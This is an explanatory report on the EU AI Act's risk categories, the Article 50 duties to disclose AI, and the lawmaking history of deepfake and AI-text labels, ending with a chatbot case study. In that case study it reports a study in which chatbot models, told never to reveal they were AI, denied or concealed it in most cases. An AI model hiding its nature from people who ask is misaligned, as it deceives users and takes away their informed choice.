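# The EU AI Act's risk categories and its duties to tell the public about AI

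## The Act's risk categories and its disclosure duties

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without needing national laws to implement it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the Omnibus"), which added two bans, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the wording of the disclosure duties unchanged.

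The Act covers "AI systems", which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act). A hiring tool, a chatbot and a spam filter that learns all fit that definition. The duties that apply to a system depend mostly on its use. The Act bans some uses outright. For others, it requires the maker to test and document the system before it reaches anyone. For a further group, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine made. The Act's text only partly explains why telling people is enough for some uses and far from enough for others.

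### Providers and deployers

Most duties in the Act fall on providers or deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Article 50 contains the disclosure duties. It places two on providers, two on deployers, and none on anyone else.

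The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how to distinguish providers from deployers. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will likely start from them. A public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider, even though it sells nothing. A company that takes someone else's content generator, trains it further on new data and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A newspaper whose editors draft articles with an AI tool is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not. An advertiser that orders a campaign and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A company that makes marketing videos with a generator it built in-house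 is both a provider and a deployer.

Firms outside the EU fall under the Act if they market a system there or if people in the EU use its output. For foreign deployers the Commission adds a condition: the deployer itself must foresee that use. Posting a deepfake on the open internet meets the condition. (A deepfake, in the Act's definition, is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.)

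The deployer's duties do not cover private individuals acting for purely personal purposes or online platforms that merely host or pass on other people's content, which limits what disclosure can achieve. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity, however, counts as professional. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks and labels they receive, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may impose duties of its own. But under the AI Act, if someone makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media, neither that person nor the platform has to label it visibly. Only the provider of the tool still has a duty, which is to put a machine-readable mark in the file.

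### How the Act sorts a system

A provider or deployer does best to start with Article 5, because compliance with the rest of the Act cannot rescue a banned practice. Article 5 prohibits, among other things:

- systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
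- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits;
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Its recitals give the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason. The bans apply to tools built for these purposes, and also to providers whose general image generators foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if they have not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards.

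Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. The second concerns the sensitive areas of use listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit, welfare benefits, policing and border control, where the risk comes from decisions about people, regardless of the hardware.

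A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) gives four situations where this applies, such as when the system performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory step before a human assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its assessment before marketing the system, register the system, and give the assessment to the authorities on request. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document and test the system, and complete a conformity assessment to show, before marketing, that the system meets the Act's requirements.

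Article 50 then covers systems that converse with people, generate content, read emotions or use biometric data to sort people into categories. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries almost no specific duties. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though the Omnibus softened this requirement. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, continue to apply.

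Commentators often call the Article 50 group "limited risk" systems, as does AI Act Register Pilot's *AI Act Article 50* (2026), a compliance website's guide. The Act's structure contains no such tier. Article 1(2) lists the regulation's parts, including "harmonised transparency rules for certain AI systems", and the title of the chapter containing Article 50 is equally neutral. The phrase "limited risk" comes from the four-level picture the European Commission used to present its proposal in 2021. The Commission still counts four risk categories in the Guidelines, but it describes this one as AI systems "posing transparency risks". That wording is better because "limited" suggests a ranking by severity, and a convincing deepfake can do serious damage. The group differs from the others in its kind of harm, which comes from misleading people about what they face.

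The categories also overlap. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. It also talks to applicants, so its provider must make sure they know it is a machine. Under Article 50(6), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the disclosure duties do not affect the high-risk requirements, so the provider must meet both.

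The European Commission, citing recital 137, says that complying with the disclosure duties in Article 50 does not indicate that an AI system or its output is legal. An app that makes intimate images of real people without their consent stays banned even if it marks every file and prints "AI-generated" across each picture.

### The four duties of Article 50

Article 50 has four numbered duties. The fourth covers both deepfakes and text, with different exceptions, so it takes two rows in the table.

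| Provision | Who must act | Who should learn of it | What they should learn | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system meant to interact directly with people | The person interacting | That they are dealing with an AI system | The fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person; systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences |
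| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Anyone exposed to the output, through software that detects a machine-readable mark | That AI generated or altered the content | Assistance with standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised crime-fighting uses |
| 50(3) | Deployer of an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system | The people exposed to the system | That the system is in operation | Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
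| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer who generates or alters the content | The people who see or hear it | That AI generated or altered it | Authorised crime-fighting uses; a lighter form of notice for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works |
| 50(4), text | Deployer who generates or alters text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The readers | That AI generated or altered it | Authorised crime-fighting uses; human review or editorial control, combined with someone's editorial responsibility |

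Disclosure can take the form of marking or labelling. *Marking* puts a signal in the file that software can detect and that a person may never notice. *Labelling* gives people a notice they can see or hear without any tool. Article 50(2) requires marking from the provider, and Article 50(4) in effect requires labelling from the deployer. A single product can trigger several duties. If an assistant chats with users and also draws pictures, its provider must give the notice under 50(1) and mark the pictures under 50(2). A business that uses the assistant to make a deepfake for an advertisement must label it under 50(4).

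The disclosure duties only require people to be told that AI is in use or that it made a piece of content. None of them requires anyone to explain how a system works, how often it errs or what data went into it.

Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear and distinguishable, to arrive no later than the first interaction or exposure, and to meet any accessibility rules that already apply to the product or service. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a notice fails if people can easily miss it under normal conditions, which rules out a sentence in the terms of use or a line several menus deep. If the foreseeable audience includes children, they must be able to understand the notice.

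"First" also means the first time for each person. A chatbot should tell users that it is an AI at least once at the start of every session, and a deepfake needs a label for every new viewer. If viewers are likely to join a video midway, the Commission expects the deployer to repeat the opening notice later, where possible.

### The reasons for disclosure

According to paragraph 9 of the Commission's Guidelines, which cites recitals 132 to 136 of the Act, the duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale. They are also meant to lessen the effects that AI-made content and interactions can have on democratic processes and trust in society. On its policy page for the Guidelines, the Commission adds that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI output from human work, and that they increasingly encounter emotion recognition and biometric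 categorisation without knowing it.

The disclosure duties are meant to give people an informed choice. Someone who knows that a voice on the phone is synthetic can trust it less, ask for a human or hang up. The European Commission writes in paragraph 28 that telling people they are dealing with a chatbot lets them calibrate their trust and avoid relying too heavily on the system. This works only if the notice reaches people, they understand it, and they have a better option. Paragraph 9 treats the first two conditions as achievable but cites no measurements of either.

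Fraud and impersonation are harder to address, because a swindler who clones a voice will not add the label that Article 50(4) requires. The Act depends instead on the provider's marking, which is in the file before the swindler receives it, and on software that checks for the mark at some later point.

The Act appears to rely on disclosure where people can protect themselves once they know AI was used, and on its high-risk rules where they can't. Article 7 lists criteria that the Commission must weigh before adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III, including whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and whether anyone can easily correct or reverse the result. Knowledge alone does little for people who can't opt out, have little power or can't get the result changed. A claimant who learns that software scored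 a benefit application still needs the benefit and cannot apply to a competing welfare office, whereas a reader who learns that AI made a picture can stop believing it. This distinction is an inference from the Act's structure, since Article 7 does not govern the disclosure duties in Article 50, but it fits how the Act divides most uses between the two sets of rules.

### Three audiences for transparency

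In the AI Act, "transparency" covers information for three audiences. Article 50 concerns only the information for people exposed to an AI system or its output.

The deployer receives far more information, at least for high-risk systems. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover, in particular, the system's purpose and proper use. Under Article 9, giving deployers information, and training where appropriate, is one of the ways to reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can use these instructions to judge whether the tool suits its patients and staff.

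Regulators can examine the design and testing of a high-risk system even if the public knows nothing about it. Under the amended Article 11, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system's technical documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (the independent assessors) the information they need to judge whether it complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

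The audiences overlap in one case. Article 26(11) requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The European Commission treats this duty as separate from Article 50 because the information is different, but it allows deployers to give both sets of information in a single notice.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act treats it separately from the systems built on it. Chapter V places duties on the model's provider. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 50 applies to systems, including general-purpose systems such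 as all-round assistants, and does not explicitly apply to models. A company that sells only access to a model therefore has no marking duty under Article 50(2), while a company that builds an image app on that model does. The European Commission still encourages model providers to build in marking because it makes compliance easier for everyone downstream. It also notes that marking can form part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires from providers of systemic-risk models.

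### The timetable after the Omnibus

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, and AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the two new bans |
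| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

The dates for Annex III and the new bans are in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which reproduces the amended article. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the four-month grace period for marking. In recital 2 of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers explained that they delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national bodies responsible for supervision and assessment were late. The delay gave Annex III systems 16 more months and Annex I products another year.

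The grace period for marking covered only Article 50(2), so an older chatbot that also generates pictures had to identify itself as AI from 2 August 2026, even though its pictures could go unmarked until 2 December. Content that AI generated before 2 August does not need to be marked or labelled retroactively. But for text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts, so an article that AI wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless the exception for editorial control applies.

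The job-interview chatbot must already tell applicants that it is a machine, but because of the postponement, the Act will not require its provider to test it for bias until December 2027. Until then, disclosure is most of the protection the Act gives those applicants, although the Article 5 bans and other laws, including those on data protection and equal treatment, still apply.

### Fines and enforcement

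A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional or negligent, and the offender's cooperation.

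Breaches of a high-risk provider's duties carry the same maximum fine as breaches of the disclosure duties, €15 million or 3%, according to SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*. The €2 billion company could therefore be fined up to €60 million for a missing chatbot notice and up to €60 million for an untested recruitment system, though the actual fines could differ widely. Banned practices carry a higher maximum of €35 million or 7%, which is €140 million for this company. The disclosure duties and the high-risk duties differ in how much work a company must do before launch.

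National market surveillance authorities, the same kind of body that polices unsafe products, enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, takes over where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. For example, the AI Office oversees an assistant that its developer runs on its own model, while the national authority oversees a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model. For emotion recognition, deepfakes and text, the AI Office has a role only if the company that provides both the system and the model is also the deployer. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, not only a victim, may complain under Article 85, which EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces.

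Companies can make supervision easier by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary code on marking and labelling. If the European Commission judges a code adequate, authorities focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count compliance in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's to find any gaps.

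By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which supervisory authority would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At EU level, the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those powers allow the Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

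The Commission first used them on 1 September 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The requests concerned safety, security and copyright, which Chapter V covers for model providers. An information request is an early step and does not establish that a company broke the law. No fine or formal decision under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the duties began to apply and days after the grace period for marking ended.

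## How lawmakers chose labels over certification for deepfakes and AI-written text

For about a year, the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act wanted to classify systems that produce deepfakes or human-seeming text as high-risk. Providers would have had to put these systems through a conformity assessment, and the public would still have received a notice. The final Act requires the notice but not the assessment.

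The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what they want to change and then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues.

### The Commission's starting point

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trace the law to an expert group's ethics guidelines and the Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a consultation document from February 2020. In the White Paper, the Commission wanted binding requirements mainly for risky uses of AI in sensitive sectors, such as healthcare or transport. Makers of other systems could join a voluntary scheme and earn a quality label. The Commission also wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.

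The proposal of April 2021, COM(2021) 206, wrote that last idea into a draft law. Its Article 52 required disclosure in three situations, which Influence (2021), a British public relations magazine, summarised: when a system interacts with people, when it detects emotions or sorts people using biometric data, and when it generates or manipulates content. The third duty covered only deepfakes, in images, audio or video. It fell on the "user", the proposal's word for a deployer, with exceptions where freedom of expression or of the arts and sciences required them. The proposal set no disclosure duty for AI-written text and did not require anyone to build a mark into generated files. Lawmakers had other systems in mind, and the proposal's 108 pages contained the word "chatbot" only once, as The Japan Times (2023) pointed out.

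The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal gives two main reasons for requiring only disclosure. First, these systems pose a risk of manipulation, and people who know what they are dealing with can make an informed choice or step back. Second, the Commission wanted to keep the rules proportionate, with heavy burdens only where a system was likely to threaten safety or fundamental rights, and minimal duties to inform for everyone else. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

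The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options, from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. This comparison explains why the Commission did not want to certify everything, but not whether a deepfake generator should count as high-risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in the impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. Classifying deepfakes was therefore a matter of judgement, which other lawmakers could reasonably dispute.

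The proposal classed software that police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk, but not deepfakes themselves, as the European Parliament's *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI Act* (2022) notes. It therefore required more testing of police deepfake detectors than of the tools that make deepfakes. This was odd but had some logic, since a detector's mistake could count against a suspect in a criminal case. The Council took police detectors off the high-risk list in its position of December 2022, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets beside the other institutions' texts, and the final Act leaves them off.

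### The attempt to make generated content high-risk

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led the European Parliament's work on the bill as rapporteurs, the members who draft the Parliament's position. They worked jointly for the committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Their draft report, European Parliament (2022), is dated 20 April 2022, and they presented it to the committees on 11 May.

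Amendment 297 of the draft added a heading, "Other applications", to the high-risk list in Annex III. It covered systems meant to generate complex text from limited human input, if the result "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". Its examples ranged from journalism and opinion pieces to fiction, scripts and scientific papers. It also covered systems meant to produce audio or video that resembles real people and significantly distorts or fabricates what happened. It did not include still images, so it would not have covered a tool that made only fake photographs.

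The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, gave their reasons in a new recital, 40a. A deepfake can manipulate viewers and harm the person it depicts. Systems they called "AI authors" can deceive readers or expose them to built-in biases and inaccuracies. The rapporteurs therefore wanted such systems to face both transparency duties and high-risk requirements. They added that a high-risk label did not make a system undesirable, and that meeting the requirements would make it more trustworthy and more likely to succeed commercially.

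The draft did not change the Commission's Article 52, so the duty to disclose deepfakes stayed. A separate amendment required users of text generators to tell readers, each time they were exposed to the text, that a machine had written or altered it. Neither this duty nor the high-risk entry had an exception for human review or editorial responsibility. Under the April 2022 wording, a newspaper would have had to tell readers that an article was AI-drafted even if it had checked every line.

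The exception appeared less than two months later in amendment 3237 of 13 June 2022, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş Tudorache related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The amendment exempted text systems "used exclusively for content that undergoes human review", provided that a person or company established in the EU was liable for the publication or held editorial responsibility. It also exempted deepfake systems used exclusively for evidently artistic, creative or fictional films and similar works. Benifei and colleagues tabled a rival version, amendment 3238, which exempted artistic and fictional text but had no provision on editors.

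On 6 February 2023 the rapporteurs circulated a compromise text that included the idea, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*. The text kept Tudorache's editorial exception but no longer required the responsible person to be established in the EU, judging by the wording quoted in *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT*, an article on the legal research site AI-Regulation.

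The core wording of the high-risk entry was almost ten months old by that February, but much of the commentary treated it as a hurried response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The rapporteurs had worried about machine-written news before most of the public had tried a chatbot.

### Who objected, and whether they read the text correctly

The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) argued that the entry would catch harmless products such as the writing aid Grammarly and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The think tank wanted lawmakers to deal with misinformation through laws for particular sectors, such as the Digital Services Act. It gave the example of invented content, which is fine in a novel but a problem in a scientific journal, even if the same software wrote both. According to The European Conservative,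 centre-right members of the Parliament also complained that the entry would class many harmless activities as risky. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that the entry was too narrow because it singled out text generators and left out other general-purpose systems.

The newsletter article *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* disputed the first complaint. It argued that ChatGPT publishes nothing by itself, and that its users know a machine wrote the draft and can review it before use, so the text does not "falsely appear" human to them.

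Both sides seem to have overstated their case. Copilot mainly writes code and Grammarly mostly corrects what a person has already written, so neither fits well in the category of complex text generated from limited human input. But the defence of ChatGPT works only if "a person" in the amendment means whoever types the request, and it could just as well mean someone who later reads the article. The exception also covered only systems used *exclusively* for reviewed content, which the provider of a chatbot with millions of users could not promise, though a publisher could for a tool built for its own newsroom.

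The newsletter's author had a second objection, which is harder to answer. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed there. An area called "Other applications" has no boundary, so the Commission could have used it to make almost any system high-risk without going back to the Parliament and the Council.

In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) questioned whether the Act's risk categories suit general-purpose systems. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, they wrote, but the purpose of a general-purpose system depends on whoever uses it. They argued that if the high-risk rules apply only once someone puts the system to a high-risk use, they come too late, because flaws in the training data have already spread into many applications. Applying the rules to every general-purpose system because it might serve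 a high-risk use would over-regulate. Under the drafts of the time, a provider could also avoid the rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The paper proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties, and regular monitoring for large-scale risks modelled on the Digital Services Act.

### What replaced the idea

Members of the Parliament postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April 2023 so they could rethink their approach to systems like ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. By 11 May, lawmakers were saying chatbots would not count as high-risk, Euronews (2023) reported. On 14 June, the full Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to adopt a position that no longer included the entry for deepfakes and AI-written text.

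Large technology companies had lobbied behind the scenes to keep their products out of the high-risk class, according to unnamed sources cited by Daily Sabah. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because lawmakers could have dropped the entry for its drafting problems alone.

In its place the Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build chatbots and image generators. Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption* explains that providers of these models would have had to assess and mitigate possible risks and register the models before release. Generative systems such as ChatGPT would have had to disclose that their content was AI-generated. The Parliament's committee report, European Parliament (2023), also extended the deepfake duty to text, but only where content shows people, without their consent, appearing to say or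 do things they never did. The label would also have named whoever made the deepfake, where possible.

The two institutions reached a deal in December 2023. The resulting text added the marking duty for providers and the deployer's duty for text on matters of public interest, with its editorial exception (January 2024 version, published by the law firm Schoenherr, 2024). The Commission's proposal had nothing like the marking duty, which probably came from the Parliament's wish to make the companies behind generative AI responsible for disclosure.

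The final Act brought back Tudorache's exception but changed what it exempts. In 2022 it would have exempted a whole system from the high-risk class, which worked only if every user of that system reviewed every text. In the final Act it exempts a single published text from the labelling duty, so a newspaper can rely on it even if another customer of the same chatbot publishes unreviewed articles.

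Part of the high-risk idea survived in Annex III. The 2022 draft had also listed systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to influence how people vote. Point 8(b) of the final annex covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or people's voting behaviour, whoever uses them. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

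| Version | Deepfakes | AI-written text | Provider of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | User discloses | No duty | No duty specific to generated content |
| Rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | User discloses | User discloses, every time | High-risk requirements for text generators and for audio and video tools that imitate real people |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | User discloses and, where possible, names the maker | User discloses only if the text fabricates what people said or did | Discloses that content is AI-generated; model provider also assesses and mitigates risks |
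| Final Act, 2024 | Deployer discloses | Deployer discloses if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless the editorial exception applies | Marks output; separate duties for general-purpose models |

The last column shows where the Act addresses most of the rapporteurs' safety concerns. The Act requires testing before release for the most capable models, covering risks on a very large scale, but has no equivalent test for an ordinary text generator or face-swapping app.

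### What certification could have tested

"Certification" is a loose term here, since providers carry out most conformity assessments for Annex III systems themselves. Still, any assessment needs something to measure. Gasiola and colleagues note that the high-risk requirements scale with a system's intended purpose, and Frohnapfel and colleagues note that the accuracy required also depends on that purpose. A tester can check how often a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants, and whether it does so more often for women than for men. A program that writes both novels and tax advice has no comparable error rate. For deepfake software, a better score on the usual measures would mean a more convincing deception.

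This argument is much stronger for text than for deepfakes. A face-swapping app has a fairly narrow function, so its provider could test whether it refuses to depict people who have not consented and how easily users get around the refusal. The Omnibus's ban on non-consensual intimate images comes close to this approach, since it depends partly on the provider's safeguards. Lawmakers could have written a testing duty for deepfake tools in 2023 without deciding what a general chatbot is for.

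The election entry follows the same logic. Unlike "AI authors", a system built to sway voters fits the high-risk regime because it has a purpose that a provider can state and an assessor can examine. But a general image generator can produce the same material even if no one intended it for elections.

Certification would also have helped people whom a label does not. A caption saying that a video is fabricated does little for the woman shown in it, especially if viewers share it anyway. Recital 40a of the 2022 draft recognised this harm.

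Disclosure avoids the problem of purpose because it attaches to the output. The same label works on an advertisement, a news clip or a prank, and it costs far less than an assessment. But readers must still judge whether labelled content, such as a chatbot's legal opinion, is correct and what to do about it. Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that authenticity was the main risk of generative AI, and pointed to factual mistakes and to overreliance on, for example, ChatGPT's legal expertise.

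Another worry was enforcement, which Fernandez, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, raised about the 2021 proposal. Under that proposal, only the person using a deepfake tool had to disclose anything. The marking duty partly addresses this worry because it does not rely on that person's honesty.

### What the recitals support

Recitals 132 to 137 of the final Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, contain the lawmakers' official reasons for the disclosure duties but no reason for rejecting certification. Recital 132 applies the duties to systems that could deceive people or impersonate someone, whether or not the Act classes those systems as high-risk. This is compatible with Benifei and Tudorache's wish for both disclosure and certification.

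In recital 133, lawmakers justify marking by the volume of synthetic content and the difficulty of telling it from human work. Some of the harms they want to prevent, such as the loss of trust in information, affect society as a whole, and individual readers' informed choices do little to prevent them. Marking addresses these harms better than labelling does, because software can check millions of files for marks. But lawmakers required marking only as far as it is technically feasible.

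The editorial exception in recital 134 has a different rationale. A reader of a reviewed article isn't told that AI was used, so the exception can't be meant to support informed choice. It makes sense only if an editor who checks the text and takes responsibility for it protects readers at least as well as a label would. This is closer to the reasoning behind the high-risk rules, which require a responsible person to deal with the risk before the public is exposed to it, although the Act doesn't test how well the editor does this.

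Recital 135 leaves practical arrangements for detection and labelling to codes of practice. Recital 136 connects the duties to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to identify and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Marks and labels help them find AI-generated content. The Center for Data Innovation had suggested using the same law to deal with misinformation. But its systemic-risk duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a deepfake that spreads through small websites or private messages may never pass through a company that has to look for the mark.

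## A chatbot that must say it is a machine

A clothing retailer's website has a chatbot that answers questions about sizes, deliveries and returns. The retailer bought it from a software firm that sells it under the firm's own brand to hundreds of shops. Article 50(1) requires the software firm to design the chatbot so that customers learn they are dealing with an AI system.

### When the duty applies

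The European Commission divides the provision into four required elements. The chatbot must be an AI system, which excludes a menu that returns fixed replies under simple rules. Its provider must intend it to interact, so that information or actions can pass in both directions. One question and one reply are enough, and the chatbot may start the exchange. The interaction must be direct, which excludes an AI tool that only suggests wording to an employee who writes to the customer. Finally, the interaction must be with a natural person, whether a shopper or a professional buyer, so messages between two programs do not count.

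The retailer's chatbot meets all four conditions, even if staff are on standby to step in. When a service mixes AI replies with replies from employees, it must disclose the AI ones unless an employee has properly reviewed and sent them.

Article 50(1) falls on the provider because it is a design requirement. The software firm can build the notice into the chatbot once for every shop that uses it. The retailer, as deployer, has no duty under this provision, but it would if it had built the chatbot itself.

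### What counts as a notice

Providers may choose how to inform people. A chatbot can open with a sentence about being an AI, or the provider can place a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" next to the input box. On the phone, the European Commission expects a spoken statement at the start, and does not accept a distinctive tone by itself. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do. Other methods are insufficient on their own:

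- a clause in the terms and conditions or the product documentation;
- a machine-readable mark that the customer cannot perceive;
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like persona that may mislead people;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which does not explain what the system means for the user.

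A chatbot that appears as "Emma, your shopping assistant", with a photograph of a smiling woman, would not meet Article 50(1) unless it also came with a plain statement that Emma is an AI. The Code of Practice covers only marking and labelling. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must work out their own measures for Article 50(1), taking the Guidelines into account.

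### When the customer asks

The European Commission also expects a chatbot to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave 784 people from 49 countries realistic scenarios and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. In others, they asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or proposed a video call, and in more than a third they did not explicitly probe at all.

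The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about revealing its identity. Text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. The wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model. When the researchers told the best performers never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. The tests took place in the first half of 2026, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a provider cannot assume that a model will answer honestly by default.

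The finding about instructions shows a weakness in a duty that covers only providers. If the software firm lets shops add instructions, a shop could stop the chatbot from answering honestly with a single sentence. The European Commission holds the provider responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", which leaves it unclear who is responsible for a change the shop makes later. It is safer for the provider to build a notice into the interface that the shop cannot remove than to rely on the model's replies.

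### Companions and reminders

If the software firm instead sells a companion app that talks with lonely users every evening and remembers their troubles, a single notice is unlikely to be enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders when users may become emotionally attached, when they include children or other vulnerable people, and when the risk of misleading them is greater, as with financial or health advice. It includes complaints handling in this last group, so the retailer's chatbot may also need reminders if it deals with disputed refunds. Providers must also avoid showing so many notices that people start to ignore them.

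It is doubtful whether reminders prevent attachment. In an opinion paper from February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. According to The Independent, Laestadius told reporters that the evidence does not currently support the idea that users would be less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in chatbots because they believe a non-human will not judge or tease them. A reminder tells those users something that already attracts them to the chatbot. The paper is based on existing research rather than a trial of reminders, and the two researchers call for more work on timing and wording.

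*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) favours models that identify themselves as AI when asked directly. This would interrupt role-play less often than a timed reminder, but it protects only users who think to ask.

Consumer law also requires the seller of a paid service to disclose AI before the customer is bound by the contract if AI is an essential characteristic of the service, as it may be for a subscription to a companion chatbot. This duty applies even if the AI is obvious.

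### Agents that act for someone

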